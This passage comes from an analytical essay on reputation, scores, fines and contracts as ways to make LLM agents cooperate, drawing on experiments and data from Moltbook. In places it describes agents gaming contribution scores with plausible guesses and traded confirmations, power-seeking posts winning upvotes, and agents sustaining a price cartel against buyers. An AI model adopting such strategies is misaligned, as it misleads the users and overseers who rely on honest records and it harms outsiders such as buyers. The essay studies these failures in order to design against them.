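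A few well-designed agents might therefore be enough to start cooperation, but they have to refuse to help free riders, because an altruist that helps everyone gives a selfish agent no reason to change. If an operator has to supply the first helpers at its own expense, it is providing a collective good for the others.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a donation game over several generations, with new agents learning from the strategies of successful earlier ones. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most and groups of GPT-4o agents the least. Each group used only one model, and agents knew only what had happened in the previous round to their partner and to that partner's earlier partners. Zhu and colleagues point out that the game had a fixed length, so perfectly selfish agents that knew this would have had no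 reason to give. The cooperation among Claude agents may therefore reflect the model's habits more than the value of a reputation.

Those habits can change from one release to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always defected in the one-off games that Tewolde and colleagues ran without any mechanism. Vallinder and Hughes used a different game and gave agents some history, so the comparison isn't exact, but operators can't assume that a new version of a cooperative model will also cooperate.

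Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models contributed less to a public good than conventional ones, which raised the worry that better reasoning makes agents more selfish. Tewolde and colleagues have since found that newer models defect in one-off games whether or not they reason first, and the strongest reasoning models in ALIGN cooperated fully when it was to their advantage. These results make it seem less likely that better reasoning causes selfishness, and they suggest that agents that reason well need the right incentives to cooperate.

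### Why the results differ

Both recent studies told agents to look after their own interests and reminded them that others would learn what they had done, so these instructions can't explain why reputation produced so much more cooperation in ALIGN than in the other study. The designs do differ in several ways.

| | Tewolde and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | Zhu and colleagues, donation game |
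|---|---|---|
| Population | Six models mixed together | Copies of one model |
| Cost and benefit of helping | 1 and 2 | 1 and 5 |
| Value of the next round | 80% of this one | 99% of this one |
| Record | Actions and points from three rounds | Written judgments from all rounds |
| Cooperation | 36% or 41% | 60% to 100% |

Reputation gives agents a much stronger incentive to cooperate in ALIGN's game than in the prisoner's dilemma. In ALIGN's game, an agent that refuses to help once saves 1 unit but could lose benefits worth about 200 if everyone then refused to help it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects once saves 1 point but loses about 2 if its partners defect in return for as long as the record shows the defection. An agent could easily misjudge whether defecting is worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma, but is unlikely to make that mistake in ALIGN's game.

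Weak incentives can't be the whole explanation, because repetition reached 77% with the same prisoner's dilemma and the same chance of another round. Two agents who keep meeting can respond directly to what the other did, whereas an agent with changing partners depends on strangers to read its record and draw the right conclusion.

Cooperating with strangers is easier for an agent when they are copies of itself. If one copy decides to reward helpers, the others probably will too. In a mixed population, one model may reward good records while another ignores them, and even a few free riders can give many agents reason to distrust others. Shared deployments will usually contain agents from several developers, so a mixed population is the more realistic test.

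The form of the record probably also matters. A line reporting that an agent "played A0" and received 2 points leaves the reader to work out whether that was good, whereas ALIGN's messages include an interpretation. A fair comparison would give the same mixed population both kinds of record, which neither study did.

Agents in RepuNet and in ALIGN's market could also choose whom to deal with, unlike those in the prisoner's dilemma and the donation game. Choice makes a good reputation more valuable, because a well-regarded agent gains partners as well as better treatment from them. Choice also protects contributors, who can stop dealing with a free rider without having to free-ride themselves.

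The effect of model generation is harder to judge, because most of the models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. The pattern in ALIGN suggests that more capable models will follow incentives more closely, which would make a well-designed reputation system more reliable and a badly designed one less reliable. But the newer models in Chen's experiments tended to copy the behaviour they saw in the logs, so a group's early history might matter even when the incentives are good.

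### Private favours and collective goods

ALIGN's tests all involve pairs. An agent that gives 1 so that its partner receives 5 is doing a private favour, and the next agent can individually reward or refuse the giver. A tester in the tool directory helps nine agents at once, including those that never test anything. ALIGN's high cooperation rates therefore show that language models can sustain favours through reputation, but not that they would maintain a directory.

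Reputation did poorly in the public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues used, which directly tests a collective good. But the game left out what seems to be the most important part of the human solution, the ability to withhold help from free riders alone. Its agents could respond to a free rider only by withholding contributions from the whole group. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, and in the experiments by Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck, contributors received private help that others could deny to free riders.

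Hu and colleagues found a slower decline when contributions were visible, but their groups stayed together for the whole game, so we can't infer from this result what a record would achieve among agents that keep meeting strangers.

Both recent studies also let information about agents spread without anyone giving up any payoff to report it. Tewolde and colleagues showed each agent an automatic record, and ALIGN required every receiver to post a message, so no agent could free-ride on others' reports.

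An experiment closer to the directory would alternate between testing tools and exchanging favours, with one log covering both. With an 80% chance of another round and perfect monitoring, testing is worthwhile only if good standing is worth at least 8.75 credits a round, so the researchers could make it worth 6 credits in some groups and 12 in others. Agents that respond to incentives as well as ALIGN's best models should test tools in the 12-credit groups but not in the 6-credit groups. If agents test in both, they have some other motive, and if they test in neither, they probably don't expect the others to act on the log.

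The researchers could then mix several models, charge for reports and announce a final round, making one change at a time to see which one makes the arrangement fail. A successful arrangement would still need testing in a working system. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), which studies how social norms emerge among language-model agents, warns that the public goods game is highly simplified and may not carry over to real situations. In a real directory, for example, agents would also have to judge whether an entry was good.

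## What visible scores reward: evidence from Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the largest place outside the laboratory where agents earn a public score. It opened on 28 January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment on one another's posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. An agent's *karma* is a running total of the approval it has received. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the homepage has a karma leaderboard.

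Most agents reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent regularly fetches a checklist from the site and follows it. It reads the feed and may comment or post. Nobody pays it for this, but high karma does go with more attention. Of posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma, 96% received a response, compared with about half of all posts.

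Moltbook provides evidence of how agents act when others can see their scores, but not of whether scores would lead them to supply a collective good that takes substantial work. A post takes little computing time, and other agents don't depend on it as they would on a reliable directory entry. If every agent posted twice as much, the group might be worse off, because useful posts would be harder to find.

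### Did approval change what agents did?

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 148,335 agents through Moltbook's first month and concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards. The study compared each agent's behaviour before and after its most upvoted post.

Feng and colleagues first looked at how closely posts matched the *persona*, an agent's description of itself. Among 9,214 agents with a usable persona and at least three posts, 71% moved away from it after their most upvoted post. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also calculated the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. The share fell from about 60% among the agents with the most karma to about 35% among those with a karma of 5. They interpreted a share above 50% as a sign that approval had made the agent more active.

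Neither comparison included similar agents that had not received the approval, and the shares could vary in much this way even if no agent had noticed a vote. If an agent writes *n* posts and each is equally likely to be its most upvoted, the share of its posts that come after that one is, on average, (*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

| Posts the agent wrote | Expected share after the most upvoted post |
|---|---|
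| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 7 | 43% |
| 100 | 49.5% |

Agents with few posts will therefore tend to have low shares whether or not approval affects them. Chance alone can't push the expected share above 50%, so something else must explain the 60% at the top. Approval may be the cause, but the whole site also became busier. On 5 February, Moltbook began telling agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. On 9 February, agents published about 356,000 posts for a token-trading scheme, 96% of that day's total. An agent whose most upvoted post came before these events could easily have written most of its posts afterwards for reasons unrelated to approval.

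The token scheme might also explain some of the movement away from personas, because code that creates a token resembles few agents' self-descriptions. Agents also drifted from their personas over time. Among those active for at least a week, the running average similarity of posts and comments to the persona fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Any general drift like this will look like a response to the peak when posts before and after it are compared. Agents with higher-scoring peaks drifted more, which fits the claim about rewards, but they may also have joined earlier and had more time to drift.

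Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether Moltbook agents wrote more of what had earned them upvotes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive batches, for example of ten, and measured whether each batch moved towards the best-scoring 30% of the previous one and away from the worst-scoring 30%. To see what chance would produce, they repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled within each batch. The real scores gave almost the same results as the shuffled ones, so the agents do not seem to have adjusted their posts in response to upvotes.

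This test does not show whether approval made agents post more often. Researchers could find out by upvoting posts at random, much as Gallus chose newcomers at random for her Wikipedia award.

Some agents chase karma, or say they do. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists one whose profile includes the phrase "speedrunning Moltbook karma", although its owner may have written that. Across the site, changes in Moltbook's instructions had clearer effects than approval did. After a revision to the checklist instructed agents not to post merely because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. The same revision instructed them to upvote everything they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after this revision, and it changed several instructions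 at once.

### A score that almost only goes up

Zerhoudi and colleagues also counted votes on the site's first 40 days of posts and comments.

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.3 million | 6.7 million |
| Average upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Total downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |

Downvotes on Moltbook posts came to 0.6% of upvotes, whereas on Reddit they typically make up 10% to 20% of all votes. Without downvotes, an agent can do harm without losing status. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to find the ten accounts that had written the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material. Together, these accounts had 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. One had written about 25,000 posts and comments, nearly two thirds of which the classifier labeled harmful. It averaged about half an upvote for each, which added up to 13,093 upvotes, compared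 with 75 for the average author.

Votes on Moltbook may have carried some information about quality. The researchers conclude that they carried none, partly because a post's length and links barely predict its upvotes, but length and links are poor measures of quality. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that posts on themes suggested by Moltbook's own instructions, such as asking for advice on a tricky problem, averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for other posts. These posts also read more naturally and contained less advertising.

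Agents rarely commented on the posts of agents that commented on theirs. Four studies found rates between 1% and 3.3%, while Zerhoudi and colleagues give 22% to 60% for human platforms. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026), the source of one of the low estimates, notes that Moltbook's public data contain vote totals but not the names of the voters. Researchers therefore can't tell from these data how often agents traded upvotes. Li found 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma", so at least someone tried to trade them.

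Upvotes were concentrated on a few accounts. Price and colleagues found that the top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes in the first twelve days, although posting was spread much more evenly. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data run to 9 March, put the top 1%'s share at 43.5%. The most upvoted post had 886,840 upvotes in the earlier data and 7,858 in the later data. Moltbook may have removed false votes between the two datasets, but neither study establishes this. Even in the later data, karma had little to do with activity. The five agents with the most karma held 551,000 between them but had written only ten posts each on average, while the median agent had a karma of 1.

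### How much people steered the agents

Within days of the launch, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some people appeared to be posing as agents. Li tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. An OpenClaw agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas an owner may prompt it at any moment. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough for Li to class them as autonomous, 54.8% posted irregularly enough for him to class them as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

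Li was able to check this method after a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This makes sense if the owners who were steering their agents noticed the restart first.

But software can also post irregularly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their study. These agents typically waited less than four minutes between actions and often acted again far too quickly for a person, which suggests scripts that worked in bursts. The 54.8% figure may therefore count many automated accounts as human-influenced.

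Even a much lower figure would make Moltbook hard to interpret. If an owner tells an agent to chase karma, the agent's posts reflect the owner's wish for recognition and provide little evidence that the agent would want a high score without that instruction.

### Did power-seeking posts earn more upvotes?

PropensityLabs, a group that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, thinks Moltbook rewards agents for seeking power, and finds this worrying. For *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*, the group had a Gemini model examine the site's 1,000 most upvoted posts. The model flagged 93 as attempts to gain or keep influence on the platform, most often by proposing rules that would give agents more authority. The flagged posts had about 1.5 times as many upvotes as the others and twice as many comments.

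This comparison covers only posts that were already very popular, so it doesn't show that a typical power-seeking post does better than a typical post. One account, Senator_Tommy, wrote 23% of the flagged posts, so its popularity may account for much of the difference. The definition of power-seeking also included strategies for gaining karma, which makes the conclusion partly circular.

PropensityLabs adds that the 65 authors with flagged posts, about 0.5% of all authors, had received 64% of the site's upvotes. But it chose these authors from the most upvoted posts, and Price and colleagues found that 1% of accounts had 97% of the upvotes. Many other sets of 65 successful authors would also have had a large share.

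*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026), a later study of posts from April and May, found no sign that agents reward talk of their collective interests. Posts about outside events, such as court rulings and security breaches, attracted 27% to 60% more comments than other posts, but claims about what AI agents share, or what others owe them, attracted no more than usual. This doesn't refute PropensityLabs, because such claims aren't the same as power-seeking and the study measured comments, not upvotes. To test PropensityLabs' claim properly, researchers would need to draw posts at random from the whole site and compare flagged and unflagged posts by the same authors.

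### How a contribution score can fail a group

If the tool directory adopted a score like karma, agents could raise their scores without making the directory more useful, most easily by adding more entries. On Moltbook, four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li examined in detail, posting almost all of them on a single day.

Suppose the ten agents reward each new entry with favours worth 8 credits. An agent that tests a tool comes out 1 credit ahead. An agent that writes a plausible guess might spend only 0.5 credits, so it comes out 7.5 ahead, and it can write dozens of guesses a day. A larger reward wouldn't help, because it would go to guesses as well as tests. The group has to check entries before rewarding them, and if more than one guess in 16 gets through, agents will still gain credits on average by guessing.

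The group might decide to reward only entries that five other agents have confirmed. Six agents could then agree to confirm one another's guesses without reading them. If a confirmation costs 0.2 credits, each agent spends 1 credit confirming the others' entries instead of 10 on a test. Verifying identities wouldn't prevent this, because the six could be separate agents with separate owners. The players in Rand and colleagues' experiment also rewarded one another, but they mostly withheld rewards from those who contributed little. Trading upvotes regardless of contribution gives nobody a reason to contribute.

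A running total also favours those who start early. In Price and colleagues' data, the earliest quarter of Moltbook's authors averaged 1,692 upvotes each and the latest quarter averaged 1.9. The early authors had more time to collect votes, and false votes may have exaggerated the gap. When Li, Li and Zhou ranked agents each day by the comments and replies they received, the most influential agents kept changing. Both findings can be true, because a running total can keep an agent near the top long after others have lost interest in it.

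In the directory, leaders with large totals can stop testing and still collect rewards such as the prizes for the top three agents. Counting only tests from the last ten rounds would limit this. If a leader that has been testing one tool per round stops, a newcomer that starts testing at the same rate draws level after five rounds.

A score can also draw effort away from work that it doesn't count. Moltbook's agents got far more upvotes for posts than for comments, and 91% of authors never commented under their own posts. That may have more to do with the checklist than with upvotes, because for most of the period the checklist didn't tell agents to look for replies. The directory would give agents a stronger reason to neglect re-testing old entries if they earned credit only for adding new ones.

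Suppose the ten agents together add ten correct entries each round, and 5% of the correct entries go out of date every round because the tools change. After 60 rounds the directory has 600 entries, but only about 191 are still correct. Every agent has an excellent score, yet a reader who picks an entry at random will probably get bad advice. An agent could have re-tested and corrected an old entry for the same 10 credits as a new test. The group would need to reward this work too, even though it adds no entries.

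### Disputes over rank

None of these failures requires envy, pride or any other social feeling. An agent that cares only about credits would write guesses, trade confirmations, rely on an old total and ignore outdated entries, because the scoring rule rewards all of these. Replacing it with a less envious model wouldn't fix them. The group would have to change what earns credits, or choose agents that care about more than credits.

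Groups also suffer when members disagree about who ranks above whom. *Status Conflict in Groups* (Bendersky and Hays, 2012) found that groups with more disputes over members' relative standing performed worse because members shared less information. *Hierarchy and Its Discontents* (Kilduff, Willer and Anderson, 2016) found that members contributed less when they and a colleague each believed they outranked the other. Such disagreements could also harm a tool directory, which depends entirely on members sharing what they know.

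Disputes of this kind can come from feelings or from calculation. A person who feels slighted may stop helping even when rank brings no benefits. An agent that cares only about credits would stop helping only if it gained by doing so, for example by leaving a rival's entries unconfirmed when only the top few agents receive a prize. An envious agent might leave them unconfirmed even if all contributors received equal favours, much as some models in Ramamoorthy and colleagues' experiment gave up points to hurt a peer.

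A public score would settle some of these disputes, since all the agents could see who had more points, but they could still disagree about what the points were worth. An agent with 10 difficult tests might reasonably object to ranking below one with 40 easy tests. Even an agent without pride could object if favours depended on rank.

The rarity of downvotes on Moltbook is weak evidence that agents don't fight over rank, because karma brought them little and most of them rarely voted on comments. Researchers could run the directory with a ranking that brings no benefits and see whether low-ranked agents still refuse to confirm good entries by those above them. If they refuse more often than agents that can't see the ranking, the difference would be hard to explain as a calculation of benefits.

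## How much outside support a reputation system needs

Strictly, "without external enforcement" means that nobody outside the group of agents rewards contributors, penalises free riders or imposes a binding agreement. Willer thinks status works this way among people, since it needs no central organisation and is hard to destroy. But people can recognise each other and remember past behaviour on their own, while agents in a shared deployment usually rely on whoever runs the platform for identities and memory.

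### What the agents could supply themselves

A reputation system needs identities that are hard to replace and a record that nobody can rewrite. Agents must also be free to refuse partners, and a good reputation must help them achieve their objectives.

Agents can discourage new identities by having newcomers test tools for a round without benefits. If a fifth of the members are newcomers at any time and good standing is worth 10 credits a round, the group loses about 20 of the 100 credits it could have gained from favours. The trial round doesn't stop one company from running many accounts, so the group also needs to know who is behind each one. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes two ways to prove that an account belongs to a unique person. In one, verified people vouch for others they know, which operators could organise among themselves. The other uses iris scans, which require special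 equipment and an organisation that everyone trusts to run the scans.

The record is cheap to keep. Each of the ten agents could store its own copy and compare it with the others after every round. If storing an entry costs 0.01 credits, ten copies of ten entries cost the group 1 credit. But when the copies disagree, the agents have to go with the majority, and a company with enough accounts could be the majority. A public blockchain reduces this risk by having many outside computers maintain the record for a fee, but it doesn't verify that the entries are true.

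Agents can refuse partners without help, unless the platform assigns partners or an operator tells its agent to serve every paying customer. But an agent can't choose its own objectives. Its developer's training and its operator's instructions determine whether it pursues future credits or only tries to finish the present task. Like a person's upbringing, this is outside influence but not enforcement.

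The agents also need to agree on how to read the record. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that reputation may have done poorly in CoopEval partly because agents saw one another's histories but had no way to settle on a shared norm for interpreting them. A host could publish a rule, for example that it is acceptable to refuse to help an agent that skipped its last test, or the agents could vote on one. Neither option would take much effort or involve enforcement.

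### A log, a gate or a fine

An outside host running the tool directory might only keep the log and leave the agents to decide whom to help. It might also control entry by checking that each account belongs to a different company. It might go further and penalise agents that don't test, which is external enforcement.

The table shows the minimum that good standing must be worth per round in each case, if the chance of another round is 80%. The figures hold if the host and the agents notice the same missed tests, and if free riders stay in the deployment and keep paying any fines.

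| What the host does | Credits needed if all missed tests are noticed | Credits needed if half are noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the log, while the agents make newcomers test for one round without benefits | 8.75 | 17.5 |
| Keeps the log and limits each company to one permanent account | 8.75 | 10.5 |
| Does both and fines agents 8 credits for each missed test it notices | 0 | 4.5 |
| Does both and fines agents 14 credits for each missed test it notices | 0 | 0 |

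The last two rows extend the earlier formula. If the fine is *F* and the host notices a missed test with probability *q*, an agent that never tests pays *qF* a round on average. Skipping a test therefore saves it only 7 − *qF* credits, and the condition becomes

*s* ≥ (7 − *qF*)(1 − *d*(1 − *q*))/(*dq*)

Controlling entry helps most when monitoring is poor. Even with perfect monitoring, it lets the group trust newcomers at once and so avoids losing their favours. However, a host that can admit companies can usually expel them too. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes letting regulators revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and perhaps outlaw deals with unregistered agents. A host that removes agents for not testing is penalising them, even if it calls testing an entry requirement.

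Expulsion is a severe penalty because the agent loses the other nine agents' entries, which are worth 27 credits a round. If the host notices every missed test, agents will keep testing as long as the chance of another round is at least 7/27, or about 26%, even if they do one another no favours. But the directory is then no longer a collective good in Olson's sense, because agents must test to keep their access. The arrangement fails if a member passes copies of the entries to expelled agents.

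### Contracts and mediators

Operators can also agree to a binding contract under which agents pay one another. This requires transferable credits, a way to prove who tested, and someone who can collect from an agent that refuses to pay. Reputation also requires evidence of who tested, but each agent can judge this for itself and withhold favours from those it thinks did not test.

The operators also have to sign. Suppose a contract requires everyone who signs to test one tool a round. If nine of the ten operators sign, each of them gains 17 credits a round, while the tenth gains 27 without testing anything, so every operator would rather be the one that doesn't sign. They can solve this by making the contract take effect only if all ten sign. An operator that refuses then gets 0 credits instead of 20, assuming nobody tests without a contract. But any one operator can then block the agreement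 or demand better terms.

In the directory, a mediator could promise that if all ten agents delegate their decisions to it, it will run a test for each of them, and that otherwise it will run none. This requires no payments between agents, but the operators have to trust the mediator with their computing budgets. A mediator that only recommended who should test would not be enough. Tewolde and colleagues point out that neither recommendations nor non-binding talk can resolve such dilemmas, because agents still do better by free-riding.

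Agents seem capable of designing contracts and mediators, both of which outperformed reputation in CoopEval. The agents proposed their own versions and voted on them. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as profitable as free-riding, whatever the other players did. Contracts were harder to design than mediators in the trust game, where most models' contracts succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, but the rate was about 22 points lower in the public goods game. After the vote, the experimenters' software carried out the winning proposal without charge, which is the part that agents would find hardest to supply in a real deployment.

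A contract's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on a long future. If the chance of another round is 50% and the group notices only a quarter of missed tests, good standing has to be worth 35 credits a round. A contractual penalty of 28 credits would be enough on its own, even in the last round. Suppose drafting the contract and arranging for someone to enforce it costs each operator 60 credits. If the directory would otherwise stay empty, they each recover this in three rounds.

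Contracts are therefore most attractive when the operators are few and known to each other, the work is easy to verify, and agents leave too soon for reputation to work. They are less suited to getting agents to share faults they discover during their own jobs. Operators would have to define a useful report in advance, and they couldn't easily prove that an agent had found a fault and kept quiet. With reputation, each agent can judge a report's value after using it.

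Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each such arrangement, listing the infrastructure it requires, its theoretical guarantees, its test results and any safety failures. A card for the directory would show whether a supposedly self-governing group relied on its host to verify companies or collect fines.

### Do penalties weaken respect?

Willer predicts that adding formal rewards or penalties, such as fines, to a status system will generally weaken the status rewards by hiding contributors' motives. For example, people may pay their taxes out of patriotism or out of fear, and observers can't tell which, so paying earns no extra respect.

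He cites two studies that suggest such an effect. In the first, *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003), two anonymous players started with 10 units of money each. The first player could send any amount to the second, and the experimenters tripled it. The first player also stated how much they wanted back, but the second could return any amount. In 45 of the 69 pairs, the first player could threaten to fine the second 4 units for returning less than requested.

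| Could the first player threaten a fine? | Number of pairs | Average amount returned | Share of the tripled amount returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 7.8 | 41% |
| Yes, and did | 30 | 6.0 | 30% |
| Yes, but chose not to | 15 | 12.5 | 48% |

The players who threatened fines had also sent less money. After adjusting for this and for the amount requested, Fehr and Rockenbach estimated that the threat reduced returns by about 4.6 units. The difference was largest when the first player asked for more than an equal split. These players got back 22% of the tripled amount if they threatened a fine and 60% if they chose not to. When the request was modest, the threat had no significant effect.

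Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that people react badly to penalties that serve someone's greed. They note that punishing free riders in public goods games increases cooperation, and suggest this is because people see the punishment as legitimate. Their experiment therefore only weakly supports Willer's prediction. The second player reacted to what the threat revealed about the first player's motives, whereas Willer expects penalties to make it harder to tell why people contribute.

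The second study tests something closer to Willer's idea. In three experiments, Mulder, van Daele and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, introduced a penalty for not cooperating and then removed it. Participants who had experienced the penalty had less trust that the others were internally motivated to cooperate than participants who had not. Where trust was initially high, the penalty also reduced cooperation. The researchers measured trust, not status, but people probably earn less respect for contributions that no longer seem sincere.

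Penalties may also be hard to give up. Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) found in two experiments that cooperation fell after they removed a system of rewards and punishments. A moral appeal worked just as well at first, and its effects were more likely to last. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, found that people who already had such a system supported it strongly and were more pessimistic about what the group could achieve. If a platform starts with fines and is meant to rely on reputation later, its human operators may be unwilling to switch.

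An agent that counts only credits and doesn't judge motives should not react this way. If it rewards every agent that tests, it also rewards those that test out of fear. In the table above, the effects of fines and reputation add together. When half the missed tests go unnoticed, an 8-credit fine lowers the required value of good standing from 10.5 credits to 4.5.

Even for these agents, a fine makes the record less informative. If every agent tests to avoid a fine, the log doesn't show which of them would keep testing without one. The host could label tests run under threat of a fine, so that others can give them less weight when predicting an agent's later behavior.

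Fines can also lead members to free ride in ways that aren't fined. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas*, found that a penalty could leave a group worse off when members had another way to defect and did not expect others to cooperate. An agent facing a fine for skipping tests could run careless ones because they avoid the fine and take less effort than careful ones, whether or not it has any feelings about being fined.

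Language models might still react as people do, because they learn from human writing. To test this, researchers could fine agents for several rounds, remove the fine, and see whether those agents then reward testers less than agents that never faced a fine do.

### Training agents to contribute

If agents contributed because of their training, the group would not need to reward them with respect or punish them with fines. They might contribute even when nobody was watching.

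Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, developed a method of this kind for teams of language models. The models work on a question one after another, and each sees some or all of the earlier answers. An evaluator gives each answer a score, *cᵢ*, and the score of the last answer, *C*, is the team's result. In training, agent *i* receives the reward

*Rᵢ* = −*ℓᵢ* + (ρ/*n*)*C* − *P*·[*C* < *B*] + γ(*cᵢ*/*B*)*C*

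The first term is the cost of producing the answer. The second is the agent's equal share of the value of the team's result, where *n* is the number of agents and ρ sets how much the result is worth. The third is a penalty *P* that applies to every agent if the result falls below a target *B*. The square bracket equals 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise. The last term is a bonus for the agent's own work, scaled by γ. If γ is 1, *B* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.75, an agent that raises its own score from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles its bonus from 0.6 to 1.2, even if the team's result stays the same.

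Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, γ and *P* are large enough, the game has only one equilibrium of the kind they study, in which every agent contributes and the team reaches its target. Two assumptions limit the significance of this result. The first is that a model's answer always meets some minimum quality, so every agent contributes something. The second is that ρ/*n* is greater than the effort any agent needs to raise its score by one more unit. The last agent's score is the team's result, so effort is then worthwhile for that agent even without the bonus. In the tool directory, the equivalent would be an entry worth more than 10 credits to the agent that writes it, and that agent would face no dilemma.

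The method did improve the teams' answers. The table gives the share of questions that teams of three small models answered correctly. The ranges cover two combinations of models and two rules about which earlier answers they could see.

| | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Teams without the method | 68–72% | 74–79% |
| Teams with the method | 72–80% | 93–96% |
| Qwen3-8B alone, given worked examples | 67% | 92% |

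In mathematics, Qwen working alone did almost as well as the trained teams and much better than the untrained ones. The training therefore seems mostly to have recovered the performance lost by making the models work in sequence. The results also don't show that the untrained models were free-riding, since they may just have coordinated badly.

A larger obstacle for shared deployments is that the method requires control over every agent. One designer chooses the models, orders them, scores their answers, and uses the reward to train a separate policy that guides each model. In the tool directory, each operator chooses its own agent. If nine operators use agents that always test, the tenth can use one that never does and gain 27 credits a round instead of 20. The other nine have the same incentive, so training moves the free-rider problem from the agents to their operators.

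Tewolde makes a similar point about moral instructions. The designer of an open platform can't assume that every participant will give its agent the same instructions, or that an instruction to sacrifice credits will survive strong pressure to earn more. The developer of a popular model could train it to contribute by default, which would reach many operators, but operators could override the training with instructions or switch to another model. Reputation could discourage this by bringing more favours and business to operators whose agents contribute.

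### When outsiders pay for the group's cooperation

A group can use reputation to sustain something that benefits its members and harms everyone else. For companies that sell the same product, a high price is a collective good, and undercutting it is free-riding. Suppose ten sellers each earn 20 credits a round if they all keep the price high, and one could earn 27 by undercutting the rest. The temptation to undercut is then 7 credits, the same as the temptation to free-ride in the tool directory. If the sellers' agents log every price cut and refuse favours to whoever made it, a good standing worth 8.75 credits a round would sustain the cartel as well as it would sustain the directory.

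Experiments can easily miss this harm because they usually include only the group's members. In CoopEval's traveller's dilemma, two sellers get the highest cooperation score when both charge the top price, and the game includes no buyers who would lose from it. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their findings could help agents collude, and Tewolde argues that future tests should measure who benefits from cooperation and who loses from it.

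The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) describes a planned project on this problem by the psychologist Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies how cooperation evolves in human societies. They point out that the sanctions that sustain cooperation can also sustain harmful customs, and they plan to judge the norms that agents develop against explicit standards of fairness. These standards might come from contractualism, the view that right and wrong depend on what the people affected could agree to. Buyers would be unlikely to agree to a cartel, but they would have little reason to object to a directory of reliable tools. A directory whose members agree not to report faults in one another's products would be harder to judge.

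Fairness standards need someone to apply them. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes several layers of oversight, because agents can act too quickly for people to check everything. Automated monitors would look for signs of fraud or manipulation, and a second automated system could freeze accounts or transactions while it gathered evidence. Human experts would decide the most difficult and important cases. Every layer would rely on records that nobody could alter.

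*Virtual Agent Economies* also suggests that the law could treat a coordinated group of agents as a single entity, like a company, so that victims need not prove which agent caused the harm. If a cartel of ten had to pay 300 credits in compensation, each operator might owe 30. Sharing liability would give members a reason to stop one another from causing harm, but also to help hide it. It could be unfair to an operator whose agent had kept its own prices low, and courts would have to decide who belonged to a group that agents could join or leave within minutes.

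The log could help with both problems if outsiders can read it. Entries that praise agents for keeping prices high, or a pattern of refusing favours to agents that cut prices, would be good evidence of a cartel and its members. The agents might respond by moving to a private log, but regulators could require platforms to keep records open to inspection. They could do this without deciding who should test tools or rewarding those who do.
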